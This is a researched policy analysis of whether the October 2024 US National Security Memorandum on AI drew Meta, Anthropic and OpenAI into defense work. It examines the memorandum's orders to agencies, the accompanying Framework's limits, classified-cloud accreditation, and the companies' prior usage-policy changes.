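# Did the October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI Draw AI Companies into Defense Work?

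## What was the memorandum, and what would count as a pull?

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. In it, he told US defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models quickly, under a set of safeguards. Within six weeks, three American companies that build such models announced defense work: Meta, which owns Facebook and publishes the Llama models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

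Biden gave no orders to any company, which makes it harder to credit the memorandum with drawing the companies in, even though the sequence of events suggests it did.

### An order to agencies

Presidents run the executive branch partly by directive, a written instruction to officials that needs no vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) reports that each administration renames its national security directives. Barack Obama's were Presidential Policy Directives and Donald Trump's are National Security Presidential Memoranda, but a new name does not necessarily mean a new purpose. A directive with continuing effect stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a later president changes or revokes it.

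*Overlooked Orders* (Galvin, 2024) describes these directives as notices that inform department heads of a presidential decision and usually require them to follow up on it. Some of its examples concern private industry, such as Ronald Reagan's May 1986 order that the Departments of Defense and Commerce give American machine tool makers incentives to improve their production base. The order bound the two departments, so it would have affected the toolmakers only through any incentives those departments then offered.

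NSM-25 is the same sort of instrument. Biden addressed it to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ends with the usual provisos that agencies must carry it out within the money Congress appropriates and that nobody gains a right to enforce it against the government in court. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policy, classes the memorandum as applying mainly to government.

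Companies still had reason to read the memorandum. The law firm Covington advised that it would directly affect companies that support "national security systems", a category that includes intelligence, military command, weapons and classified computer systems. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists American AI companies among four likely audiences, along with the agencies, US allies and US adversaries. Executives could learn from the memorandum what the administration wanted from their companies and what it planned to do for them.

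Companies that followed Washington policy had about a year's notice that a memorandum was coming, though not of its contents. Biden had commissioned it in Executive Order 14110, an order on AI dated 30 October 2023 and published in the Federal Register (2023) two days later. Section 4.8 gave White House staff 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to submit a draft that would guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on the "continued adoption of AI capabilities". The word "continued" implied that some adoption was already under way. In June 2024 Maher Bitar, a senior National Security Council official, said the coming document would be "speaking to many audiences at once", CSIS reported. Biden signed it 90 days after the drafting deadline.

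### Why the government needed the companies

Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on the day Biden signed it. He said that many of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years, such as those in nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the internet, came out of public research, funding and procurement. AI began in a similar way, with the Defense Department and other agencies funding a large share of the work in the twentieth century, but private companies had driven much of the progress over the last decade. Sullivan thought it was good that taxpayers did not have to "foot the full bill" for training the models.

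Because private money funded the leading language models, the government was in an unfamiliar position. To use one, it had to strike a deal with a firm that had plenty of other customers and could say no. Sullivan worried most that the government would be slow to use the models. A country with better models could still fall behind rivals that deployed theirs faster, like a strong team that loses because nobody "put it on the field". Agencies therefore had to find easier ways to work with what he called "non-traditional vendors", such as leading AI companies and cloud providers.

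Sullivan was referring to frontier AI models, which the White House defined as general-purpose systems that perform close to the best of their time on widely accepted public benchmarks or in similar assessments. The definition has no fixed threshold, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. CSIS analysts noted that the drafters focused narrowly on the kind of system that took off after ChatGPT and mostly passed over the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face and voice recognition, although it already had significant military and intelligence uses. Only a few companies, known as frontier labs, develop such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An instruction to adopt frontier models quickly was in practice an instruction to do business with those labs or with someone who could supply their products.

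"Pull" here means government demand, money, assurance or prestige that leads a company to take defense work it would otherwise have refused or taken later. The main difficulty is establishing what the company would have done otherwise. A contract alone doesn't show pull, because the company may already have been looking for defense customers.

Assurance and prestige work partly through language, including through what political scientists call securitization. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes this as the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security. A political actor justifies urgent and exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value, and succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. Scholars disagree about whether the measures have to be exceptional (*‘Securitization’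 revisited*). This makes NSM-25 hard to classify, because Biden warned of "losing ground to strategic competitors" but the measures he ordered included a routine one, a working group on procurement. The relevant audience here is the companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that major AI firms had thoroughly adopted the national security framing by the time they advised the government on its 2025 AI Action Plan, though this doesn't establish who persuaded whom.

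### How a model reaches a classified network

An AI lab's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models, and may ban military or weapons work. Only the company can amend this policy, so a president cannot change it by writing to agencies. Changes to usage policies are therefore useful evidence, because the company makes them itself and they can be dated. Usage policies also give a supplier some power over its customer, and the White House later objected to this. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company could prevent the use of an AI system on which their missions depend.

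The government separately controls accreditation, the security approval a system needs before it may run on a defense or intelligence network. For information classified up to Secret, the Pentagon's cloud standard is Impact Level 6, or IL6. Microsoft, which sells such a service, lists the requirements in its guide *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. The provider must run dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work, physically separated from its non-federal customers. That infrastructure may connect only to SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information. Citizenship rules limit which of the provider's staff may access the data. Only a provider already under contract to the Pentagon or another federal agency may offer the service, which puts newcomers with no government business at a disadvantage.

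The Defense Information Systems Agency checks each cloud service against the standard and grants a provisional authorization. Other parts of the department can then rely on that authorization instead of running a full review, which favors companies whose services are already authorized.

A young AI company can try to meet these requirements alone, or it can put its model inside an environment that already meets them. Anthropic and Palantir jointly announced an arrangement of the second kind on 7 November 2024. Palantir, a data-analysis company that has mainly served government and defense customers, offers Anthropic's Claude models through its AI Platform, which runs in Palantir's IL6 environment on Amazon Web Services' cloud. The partners said that only a limited number of companies hold IL6 accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that companies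 that had mastered public-sector contracting had an advantage as Washington rushed to adopt AI.

These intermediaries make cause harder to establish. Palantir had a product to improve, and Amazon was both a major investor in Anthropic and its cloud supplier. A lab might enter defense work because a business partner proposed it, with no official involved at that stage.

### Three explanations and four tests

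The memorandum may have caused the companies' moves. If so, some demand or reassurance that came with it changed a decision, and Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI would have stayed out of defense work, or entered it much later, if Biden had not signed the memorandum.

The memorandum may instead have helped companies whose executives had already decided to seek defense customers, by removing an obstacle, shortening the wait or making the announcement less awkward. This would still count as a pull, but only to the extent that it changed when the companies committed or how much.

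Or the memorandum may have recorded a shift that the companies and agencies had already made, in which case the same announcements would have come at about the same time without it. The memorandum itself would then have exerted no pull, though other parts of the government might have exerted a good deal. The answer may differ among the three companies.

Four tests help separate these explanations: the order of events, whether a working channel linked the memorandum to the company, the motives people recorded, and a comparison with companies or periods the memorandum did not affect. The table shows what to expect in each case.

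| Test | If the memorandum caused the moves | If it eased them | If it recorded a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Talks and decisions begin after 24 October 2024, or at the earliest once the companies know what is coming | Plans begin earlier, and the final steps cluster after the signing | Policy changes and agreements predate the signing, and the pace afterwards is much the same |
| Working channel | A request, contract or assurance under the memorandum reaches the company before it decides | An order under the memorandum clears a particular obstacle, such as slow accreditation, before the launch | No order has had any practical effect by the time the company moves |
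| Recorded motives | Executives or internal papers give the memorandum as a reason for the decision | They give other reasons and mention the memorandum as a help | They give other reasons, and officials cite existing company work as background to the memorandum |
| Comparison | Companies and periods outside its reach show little movement | They show similar movement, later or on a smaller scale | They show much the same movement |

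Even dates, which look like the firmest evidence, can mislead in two ways. First, a company announces a move only after negotiation, legal work and security review, but what matters is when it decided, which outsiders seldom know. Second, Section 4.8 had been public since November 2023, so a company could have positioned itself for the memorandum months before it existed. A move in the spring of 2024 would therefore rule out the signed text as a cause, but not the policy process that produced it.

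A written instruction is not enough to count as a channel. CSIS analysts observed that hiring, contracting and compliance rules were long-known barriers to AI adoption that agencies had struggled to reform. An order to improve procurement may change nothing that a company would notice within six weeks. But NSM-25 has a classified annex, and officials talk to executives in private, so failing to find a channel is weaker evidence than finding one.

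Statements of motive come largely from press releases and interviews, where companies have good reason to emphasize public service over revenue. Statements executives made before any controversy, or against the company's interest, deserve more weight. A company's failure to mention the memorandum is also weak evidence about its motives. A company worried about how its staff or users would react to a defense deal had good reason to cite a presidential memorandum with safeguards attached, so if it didn't, the memorandum was probably not its main consideration.

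Comparison is the hardest test to run because Biden's orders covered the whole national security establishment at once, leaving no American frontier lab as a clean control. AI companies abroad come closer, but they dealt with different governments. The best substitute is to compare the same labs before October 2024 and after June 2026, though policy also changed between those dates. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. NSM-25 remained formally in force for another sixteen months, under an administration with its own approach to AI. If defense work grew in those months, the orders still on the books could have caused the growth, or they could have stopped mattering. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which office bought what, and under whose instructions.

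## What did the memorandum order, and which orders could reach a company?

Under Biden's memorandum and its companion document, the Framework, an agency might buy a lab's model, approve it faster for secret networks, offer to test it, help protect it from spies, or promise to stay within certain limits when using it. The orders differ a good deal in how soon they could have reached Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI, and several had no connection with defense work.

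### Duties for agencies, offers to companies

The White House text sets about thirty tasks with deadlines counted from the signing and many more without a date, all for officials or agencies. The wording is softer where a task needs a company's help. Model testing is "voluntary", and the Defense Department must "seek to engage" with AI firms. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) described the memorandum as guidance to agencies, in coordination with the private sector.

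Biden's memorandum did not compel any company to do anything. On a press call the evening before its release, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. According to the White House transcript, a senior official replied that Congress was considering various proposals, and that the memorandum was about commitments the government could make itself.

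Section 3.2(d) comes closest to constraining companies. In it, Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for security risks, to consider whether a transaction would give foreigners access to secrets about building powerful AI. That might complicate a lab's fundraising abroad, but it wouldn't require the lab to sell anything to the Pentagon.

The memorandum did not appropriate any money, which only Congress can do. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, said the administration wanted to work with Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements, and reported strong signals of support from both parties. The public text contained no new program, budget or contract for AI labs to bid for.

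The team would have found a description of what the government hoped to buy. *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration’s AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), a Lawfare podcast, recorded an early reaction from Gavoor, an associate dean at George Washington University's law school who had attended Sullivan's speech. He said Sullivan had called the memorandum a "demand signal to industry", meaning a guide to the products companies should design and offer. The phrase isn't in the transcript of Sullivan's prepared remarks, though Sullivan also planned to take questions. Gavoor also recalled Sullivan saying that significant parts of the private sector had asked for this, which would mean some companies wanted such guidance before Biden issued the memorandum.

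### Buying models and approving them

Frontier labs had little experience of government contracting, and Biden treated this as a problem for the government to fix. In Section 4.1(d) he called for a purchasing system that would be easier for such companies to enter. Section 4.1(e) then lays out the steps:

1. Within 30 days, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, set up a working group on buying AI.
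2. Within 210 days, the group sends written recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which handles changes to the government-wide purchasing rules.
3. The council considers whether to propose amendments to those rules.

The recommendations had to serve six aims, including speeding up purchases, giving priority to a vendor's technical capability when comparing offers, and simplifying the process so that companies "without experienced contracting teams" could compete. But the group had until late May 2025 to make them, and the council could then decide to propose nothing. Unless officials moved far faster than Biden required, a lab that made a defense deal in November 2024 did so under the old rules.

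Biden ordered a committee and a set of recommendations, but Sullivan's ambitions went well beyond this. Federal News Network's *Sweeping AI memo directs potential acquisition changes* quotes him saying that adopting AI faster would mean "dramatically reimagining our acquisition and procurement system" and the ways the military tests and fields equipment. He cited Ukraine's rapid adoption of AI in its war with Russia as a model for the US military.

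One procurement order could have reached a company sooner. Biden told the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office to seek regular contact with AI companies, defense companies and investors to learn which new capabilities might be useful. This order had no deadline, and officials could have called a lab the next day. But they could also have done so without the memorandum, so a call or meeting in November 2024 would be little evidence that the memorandum had an effect unless someone recorded why it took place.

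Gavoor called procurement "the sleeper" of the memorandum and expected it to have wide effects across the government. Others doubted that agencies could carry out the reforms. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that such changes are easy to put in a memorandum but much harder to make across agencies that often resist reform. He thought they would need sustained pressure from the very top over many years. His colleague Paul Scharre estimated that the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI. Scharre argued that if the best American labs led their Chinese competitors by only 18 to 24 months, that lead meant little.

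In Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), Josh Wallin, another CNAS researcher, pointed out that agencies would have to hire experts quickly and get them security clearances while private companies were pouring money and talent into their own models. The memorandum provided no money to compete for those experts.

Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that the process for licensing generative AI services was still too slow and that technology companies had been "clamoring" for the Pentagon to revise its policies. This suggests that Biden had identified a real obstacle and that some technology companies were already trying to get past it. That is better evidence that the memorandum eased their entry into defense work than that it persuaded them to enter.

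The memorandum addresses accreditation in a single sentence. In Section 4.1(g)(iii), Biden told every agency that uses AI on national security systems to take all appropriate steps to speed up the "responsible approval" of AI systems and the accreditation of the larger systems that contain them. He set no deadline, named no rule for agencies to change and gave no target, such as a maximum number of weeks, so an agency could comply by doing very little. If an agency had acted on it, this might have been the most valuable order in the document for a lab waiting on approval.

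Biden also ordered the chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies to form an AI National Security Coordination Group within 45 days. The group would consider how to harmonize the agencies' policies on accrediting, buying and using AI, and its first joint report was due a year after the signing. A separate order required minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI on national security systems within 150 days. Common standards might eventually spare a lab from having to meet each agency's requirements separately, but neither order required anyone to produce them by the end of 2024.

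### Testing without a sale

In Section 3.3 Biden set up safety testing of frontier models. Three parts of the government would do most of it:

- The AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, would be the companies' main point of contact. Within 180 days it had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, looking for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.
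- The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could assist offensive cyber operations.
- The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had the same 120 days to seek a way of testing models for nuclear and radiological risks.

Roll Call stressed that the order to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". John Miller of ITI, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told Roll Call the 180-day deadline was feasible because the institute was already working with developers. Officials on the press call said the institute had already secured voluntary testing agreements. Biden therefore gave a formal mandate to an arrangement that companies had joined before he signed the memorandum.

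Miller saw a problem with the timetable because the institute had the same deadline for publishing its guidance on how to test models as for doing the tests. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due within a year for which the institute was fully or partly responsible, and observed that it lacked significant funding and staff.

A company could take part in all of this without selling anything to the Pentagon. The purpose was to find out what a model might help an enemy or a criminal do. Section 3.3(d) keeps this work separate from purchasing. Judging whether a model suited national security use remained the job of the agency that wanted to use it, not the institute.

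Testing could still bring a lab closer to defense work. Biden told the Energy Department to work out the technical and legal means of moving companies' proprietary models quickly and securely into its test facilities, some of which would handle classified information. A lab that took part would get to know security officials and their procedures, and might find a later defense contract less daunting. But that would take time, and the department had until February 2025 to build its testing capability.

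### Spies, chips, power and visas

The labs had things worth stealing, above all their model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a White House fact sheet issued with the memorandum, says the memorandum made foreign operations against the American AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers timely warnings about spying and cyber threats.

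The memorandum's public text is more cautious. In Section 3.2, Biden gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend improvements, and 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. He made it policy to help companies "as necessary", but the section doesn't specifically order officials to send them warnings. Such an order may be in the classified annex, which officials said dealt mainly with threats from adversaries. From the public text alone, a lab could expect some help but couldn't tell what kind or when it would come.

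Support for infrastructure was similarly loose. Sullivan said the country needed to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power to the grid. CSIS analysts put total American generating capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts and calculated that AI might consume up to a quarter of the country's electricity. Biden ordered the White House Chief of Staff's office to coordinate efforts to streamline permits and incentives for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. The analysts took the word "coordinate" as an admission that much of the authority lay with Congress and with state and local governments. On chips, Biden told agencies to use their existing powers to invest in strategic AI technologies and to encourage private investment in them.

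Biden also wanted to make it easier for foreign AI experts to work in the United States. Section 3.1(b) says that the lawful ability of highly skilled noncitizens to enter the country and work "constitutes a national security priority", which Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS called a bold statement to make about immigration during an election season. The statement carried no instruction about military contracts, and the visa order that followed it called for a meeting within 90 days to explore faster processing. Summaries of the memorandum often misapply the phrase to American leadership in AI. Biden did write that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and it is fair to infer that he regarded this as a security matter, but he did not use the phrase about it.

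Labs had reason to welcome all of this because they needed chips, electricity, foreign researchers and protection from theft. But none of it depended on taking defense work, so a company that refused every military customer would still have gained from faster permits and easier visas. These orders could have drawn a company toward the Pentagon only indirectly, if its executives wanted to show goodwill in return or thought the government would favor companies that worked with it.

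### What the Framework ruled out

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) came out the same day as the memorandum and limited what agencies could do with AI. AGORA classes both documents as applying mainly to government. The framework covers every kind of AI that forms part of a national security system, including tools that agencies already had.

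It lists nine prohibited purposes. Agencies may not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion;
- infer someone's emotional state from personal data, without a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting government staff;
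- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, without rigorous testing of the system and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output, without a sufficient warning to readers;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

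A second category, "high-impact" uses, is allowed with safeguards. It includes identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect that person's liberty or immigration status. Before such a use, an agency must write down the expected benefits and risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and arrange human oversight. The agency should not use the system if the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes a third category, which covers uses that affect federal personnel, such as hiring and promotion decisions.

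These safeguards could reach a supplier through the requirement that an agency assess the data behind a high-impact system. If the agency can't see the data itself, it must get an adequate description from the company. A lab selling a model for a high-impact use could therefore expect questions about where its training data came from.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and can renew the waiver. The officer must determine in writing that following the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Officers can't delegate this power. They must report each waiver to their agency's leaders immediately, and to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The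 Pentagon, the intelligence community and other departments must publish the number of waivers each year. Waivers apply only to the safeguards, so an officer can't use one to permit any of the nine prohibited purposes.

### Why officials expected rules to speed things up

Officials argued that limits on use would speed adoption. Sullivan said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that people who lack confidence in a system's safety are slower to experiment with it. He compared the Framework to early railroad safety standards, which he said allowed trains to run faster. On the press call, an official said the government had already seen less experimentation where law and policy were unclear.

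CSIS analysts described a mechanism that Sullivan had left out. A civil servant who tries a new AI tool might break a rule nobody has mentioned, so it is safer to avoid the tool. A list of forbidden uses and a procedure for approving risky ones let that person go ahead with the rest. More staff would then try AI tools, and agencies would presumably buy more of them.

This is plausible, though the officials offered no figures, and rules can also slow people down. Gavoor noted that civilian agencies were struggling with the White House budget office's March 2024 guidance, which told them both to feel comfortable using AI and to test it heavily for faults. The national security agencies now faced similar guidance, with a stronger push to adopt AI.

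The officials' argument was about agencies' caution, and Gavoor extended it to companies. Some Silicon Valley employees had "got cold feet" about helping the government, and Gavoor inferred that the drafters chose wording that would let companies help with less worry about how officials would use their technology. This is a reader's inference about the drafters' purpose, but such reassurance was the only way the memorandum could have affected companies within days. The prohibitions had no start date, so an executive who wanted to reassure staff could quote them on the afternoon of 24 October. At least one company, OpenAI, published a reply to the Framework.

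Just Security, an online forum on national security law, collected reactions from specialists, some of whom questioned how much reassurance the document offered. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, found most of the prohibitions "very narrowly scoped". Patel cited the ban on targeting people "solely" for exercising their rights, since an agency can usually point to some additional reason. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, noted that Biden had required no reports to Congress. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, objected that agencies would both run the waiver process and assess their own compliance.

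The nine prohibitions don't cover autonomous weapons, which is the largest gap for a company worried about weapons. The Framework leaves those to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Trump's White House ordered the department to update that directive when it issued NSPM-11 in 2026. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council could also amend the Framework without a new presidential memorandum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, welcomed this because the rules could keep up with the technology, but it also meant that officials could loosen them. A company that wanted firm limits on military use would still have had to write them into its own usage policy or contracts.

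### Which president would carry out the orders

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after signing the memorandum. The table gives the main deadlines relevant to companies, including those in the Framework.

| Days after signing | Date | What was due | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI | Biden |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Coordination group of chief AI officers | Biden |
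| 60 | 23 December 2024 | Chief AI officers and governance boards in every covered agency (Framework) | Biden |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Review of intelligence priorities; meeting on visas | Trump |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | NSA and Energy Department testing capabilities | Trump |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI on national security systems | Trump |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute's tests of two models; safeguards for high-impact uses (Framework) | Trump |
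| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Recommendations on purchasing rules | Trump |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | First progress reports to the president | Trump |

The day after the signing, McKenzie (2024) observed in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most of the deadlines would fall to the next administration. Only two of the memorandum's roughly thirty deadlines came due under Biden, and both were for setting up committees. Only one of these, for the procurement working group, came due by 5 December 2024, the end of the six weeks in which Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their defense work.

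The deadlines set only the latest dates for finishing, and agencies may have begun work before Biden signed the memorandum. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post dealing with military AI, told Roll Call that the tasks reflected several months of detailed discussion among agencies. Some officials would therefore have known what was coming.

Companies had to guess how long the orders would last. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, expected a Trump administration to "just pull the plug", because the memorandum stemmed from an executive order that the Republican platform had promised to repeal. CSIS analysts thought Trump might cancel only some provisions, since he too wanted more electricity for AI. Gavoor expected much of the policy to survive any change of president, with the civil rights provisions most at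 risk. Trump won the election on 5 November, twelve days after the signing, which left him to decide whether to carry out the faster purchasing and approval that Biden had ordered.

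## How close were the AI companies to defense work before October 2024?

By the time Biden signed NSM-25, OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed their terms to allow some national security work, and Microsoft had put an OpenAI model on a Top Secret network. Meta still banned military use of Llama and had announced no defense work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all made defense announcements over the next six weeks, but one explanation may not fit all three because they had not been equally close to defense work beforehand.

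### How strong the taboo was

Palantir and Anduril, a defense startup, had built their businesses around the Pentagon. But older internet companies and younger AI firms had mostly stayed away, partly because they wanted to recruit and keep left-leaning engineers, according to the Fortune article *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024).

Google is the best-known case. When it bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use the lab's technology for military purposes. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used the company's software to analyze drone footage. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later promised that Google would not develop AI for weapons. The company's published principles still allowed many other kinds of military work, which Google explicitly said it would not rule out.

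So even the most famous refusal was partial. A company that objects to weapons work but not to working with the military can take on a good deal of defense work without changing its position, and in 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic moved toward doing so.

### OpenAI drops a phrase

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day the company published a rewritten policy that omitted "military and warfare". It didn't announce the deletion, but The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made it widely known two days later. The new policy barred users from harming themselves or others, and still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

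OpenAI first described the rewrite as an effort to make the policy clearer and easier to read. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, then told The Intercept that the company also wanted to pursue certain national security uses, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the bans on weapons, injury and destruction of property applied to armed forces too, but wouldn't say whether they covered all military use.

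In an interview in Davos the following week, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company was already working with the Defense Department on security tools for open-source software, as Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. The project was part of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition DARPA had announced in August 2023. OpenAI had also held initial talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024).

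The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI changed its rules so that its Pentagon work could proceed, after confusion about whether the projects broke them. A spokesperson similarly told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the word "military" in the old rules allowed such projects. OpenAI therefore had a defense project before it had a policy that clearly permitted it. It changed the policy more than nine months before Biden signed the memorandum.

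OpenAI's policy change allowed more than cybersecurity work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" left OpenAI free to support the operations around weapons, including command and control. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, thought the new wording emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. Neither could say how OpenAI would apply the new policy, and the year before, the company had declined to say whether it would enforce the old one.

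### OpenAI builds a government business

During 2024 OpenAI also began selling directly to the government. Its first federal customer for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, was the US Agency for International Development. NASA bought an annual license that summer, and the Internal Revenue Service bought 150 licenses in the fall. FedScoop's *OpenAI further expands its generative AI work with the federal government*, published on 4 November, reports these purchases based on contract records and company statements. Los Alamos National Laboratory also used the product. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons, but its work with OpenAI was on biology.

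Most of these customers were civilian, and they spent little. But to sell to them, OpenAI had to learn how agencies buy software. It hired Felipe Millon, who had managed federal sales at Amazon, for its government business in Washington. It was also seeking FedRAMP Moderate, a security approval for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data.

A week before the signing, Lazzaro's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* described several signs that the company was interested in defense work. One was an existing partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that lets agencies buy from private companies with little paperwork. According to a Forbes report that Lazzaro cites, OpenAI hoped the partnership would bring it work with the Defense Department. The two companies also scheduled a joint event for government buyers on 30 October, six days after the signing. Carahsoft's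 *ChatGPT Enterprise for Government* (2024) advertised help with drafting documents and analyzing data.

The national security hires are harder to interpret. In mid-October Dane Stuckey, previously head of information security at Palantir, announced that he was taking the same job at OpenAI. Lazzaro conceded that this could be "just that—a new hire", and the job is to protect the company's own systems rather than to sell its products. The hiring of Sasha Baker, a former acting undersecretary of defense for policy, is better evidence because OpenAI put her in charge of its national security policy team. However, FedScoop's November report said only that OpenAI had hired her recently, so she may have joined after the memorandum was signed.

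OpenAI had also set up a process for deciding which national security work to accept. In its statement on the day of the signing, OpenAI (2024) said it had developed this process over "the past several months". Its product policy and national security teams would review each proposed use against the company's rules and a set of values. OpenAI probably expected a fair number of proposals, since it set up a process to review them.

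### GPT-4 on secret networks

OpenAI's technology was closer to defense work than the company itself was. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its models, already ran separate clouds for classified work. In May 2024 it deployed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in its Top Secret cloud, which has no internet connection, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft, Palantir team up to sell AI to U.S. defense, intelligence agencies*.

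On 8 August, Microsoft and Palantir announced that Palantir would run its main products on Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users could then apply GPT-4 and other models to their own data inside Palantir's software, for tasks such as logistics, contracting and planning. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, called Palantir the first industry partner to deploy Microsoft's OpenAI service in classified environments. Availability still depended on government accreditation, which was not yet complete.

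Anthropic's arrangement of 7 November has much the same structure, so Palantir had agreed three months earlier to do with OpenAI's model what it would later do with Claude. Anthropic and Palantir didn't need the memorandum to learn how a commercial model could reach a Secret network, and Anthropic could see that a competitor's model was on its way there.

OpenAI didn't sign the August announcement, so the announcement is better evidence of Microsoft's plans than of OpenAI's. Under the announced arrangement, OpenAI could profit from defense users without signing a Pentagon contract or explaining one to its staff.

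### Anthropic makes an exception for intelligence agencies

A new version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June 2024 and applied to everyone who used its products. On 26 June, the company announced that its contracts with selected government agencies could include exceptions to the policy.

Under the exceptions described in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons stayed in place. The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's safety scale, so a more capable model would have needed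 a new decision.

At the same time, Anthropic made two of its models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies and its cloud region for government customers. Agencies could now buy Claude through a supplier they already used, but Anthropic didn't name any that had done so.

Four months before the memorandum, Anthropic had already accepted intelligence agencies as customers, written terms for them and found a way to deliver its product. The November announcement extended this arrangement to defense agencies and to Palantir's accredited environment. This was a real change, but a smaller one than it would have been for a company whose rules still prohibited spying.

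### Meta keeps its ban

Meta's rules did exclude defense work. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids uses that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and lists "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" among them. It also forbids using Llama for material covered by the State Department's arms export regulations. Anyone can download and run Meta's models for free, so the company couldn't easily have checked whether a military user was complying. But a defense contractor building a product on Llama would have had good reason to worry about breaking the license.

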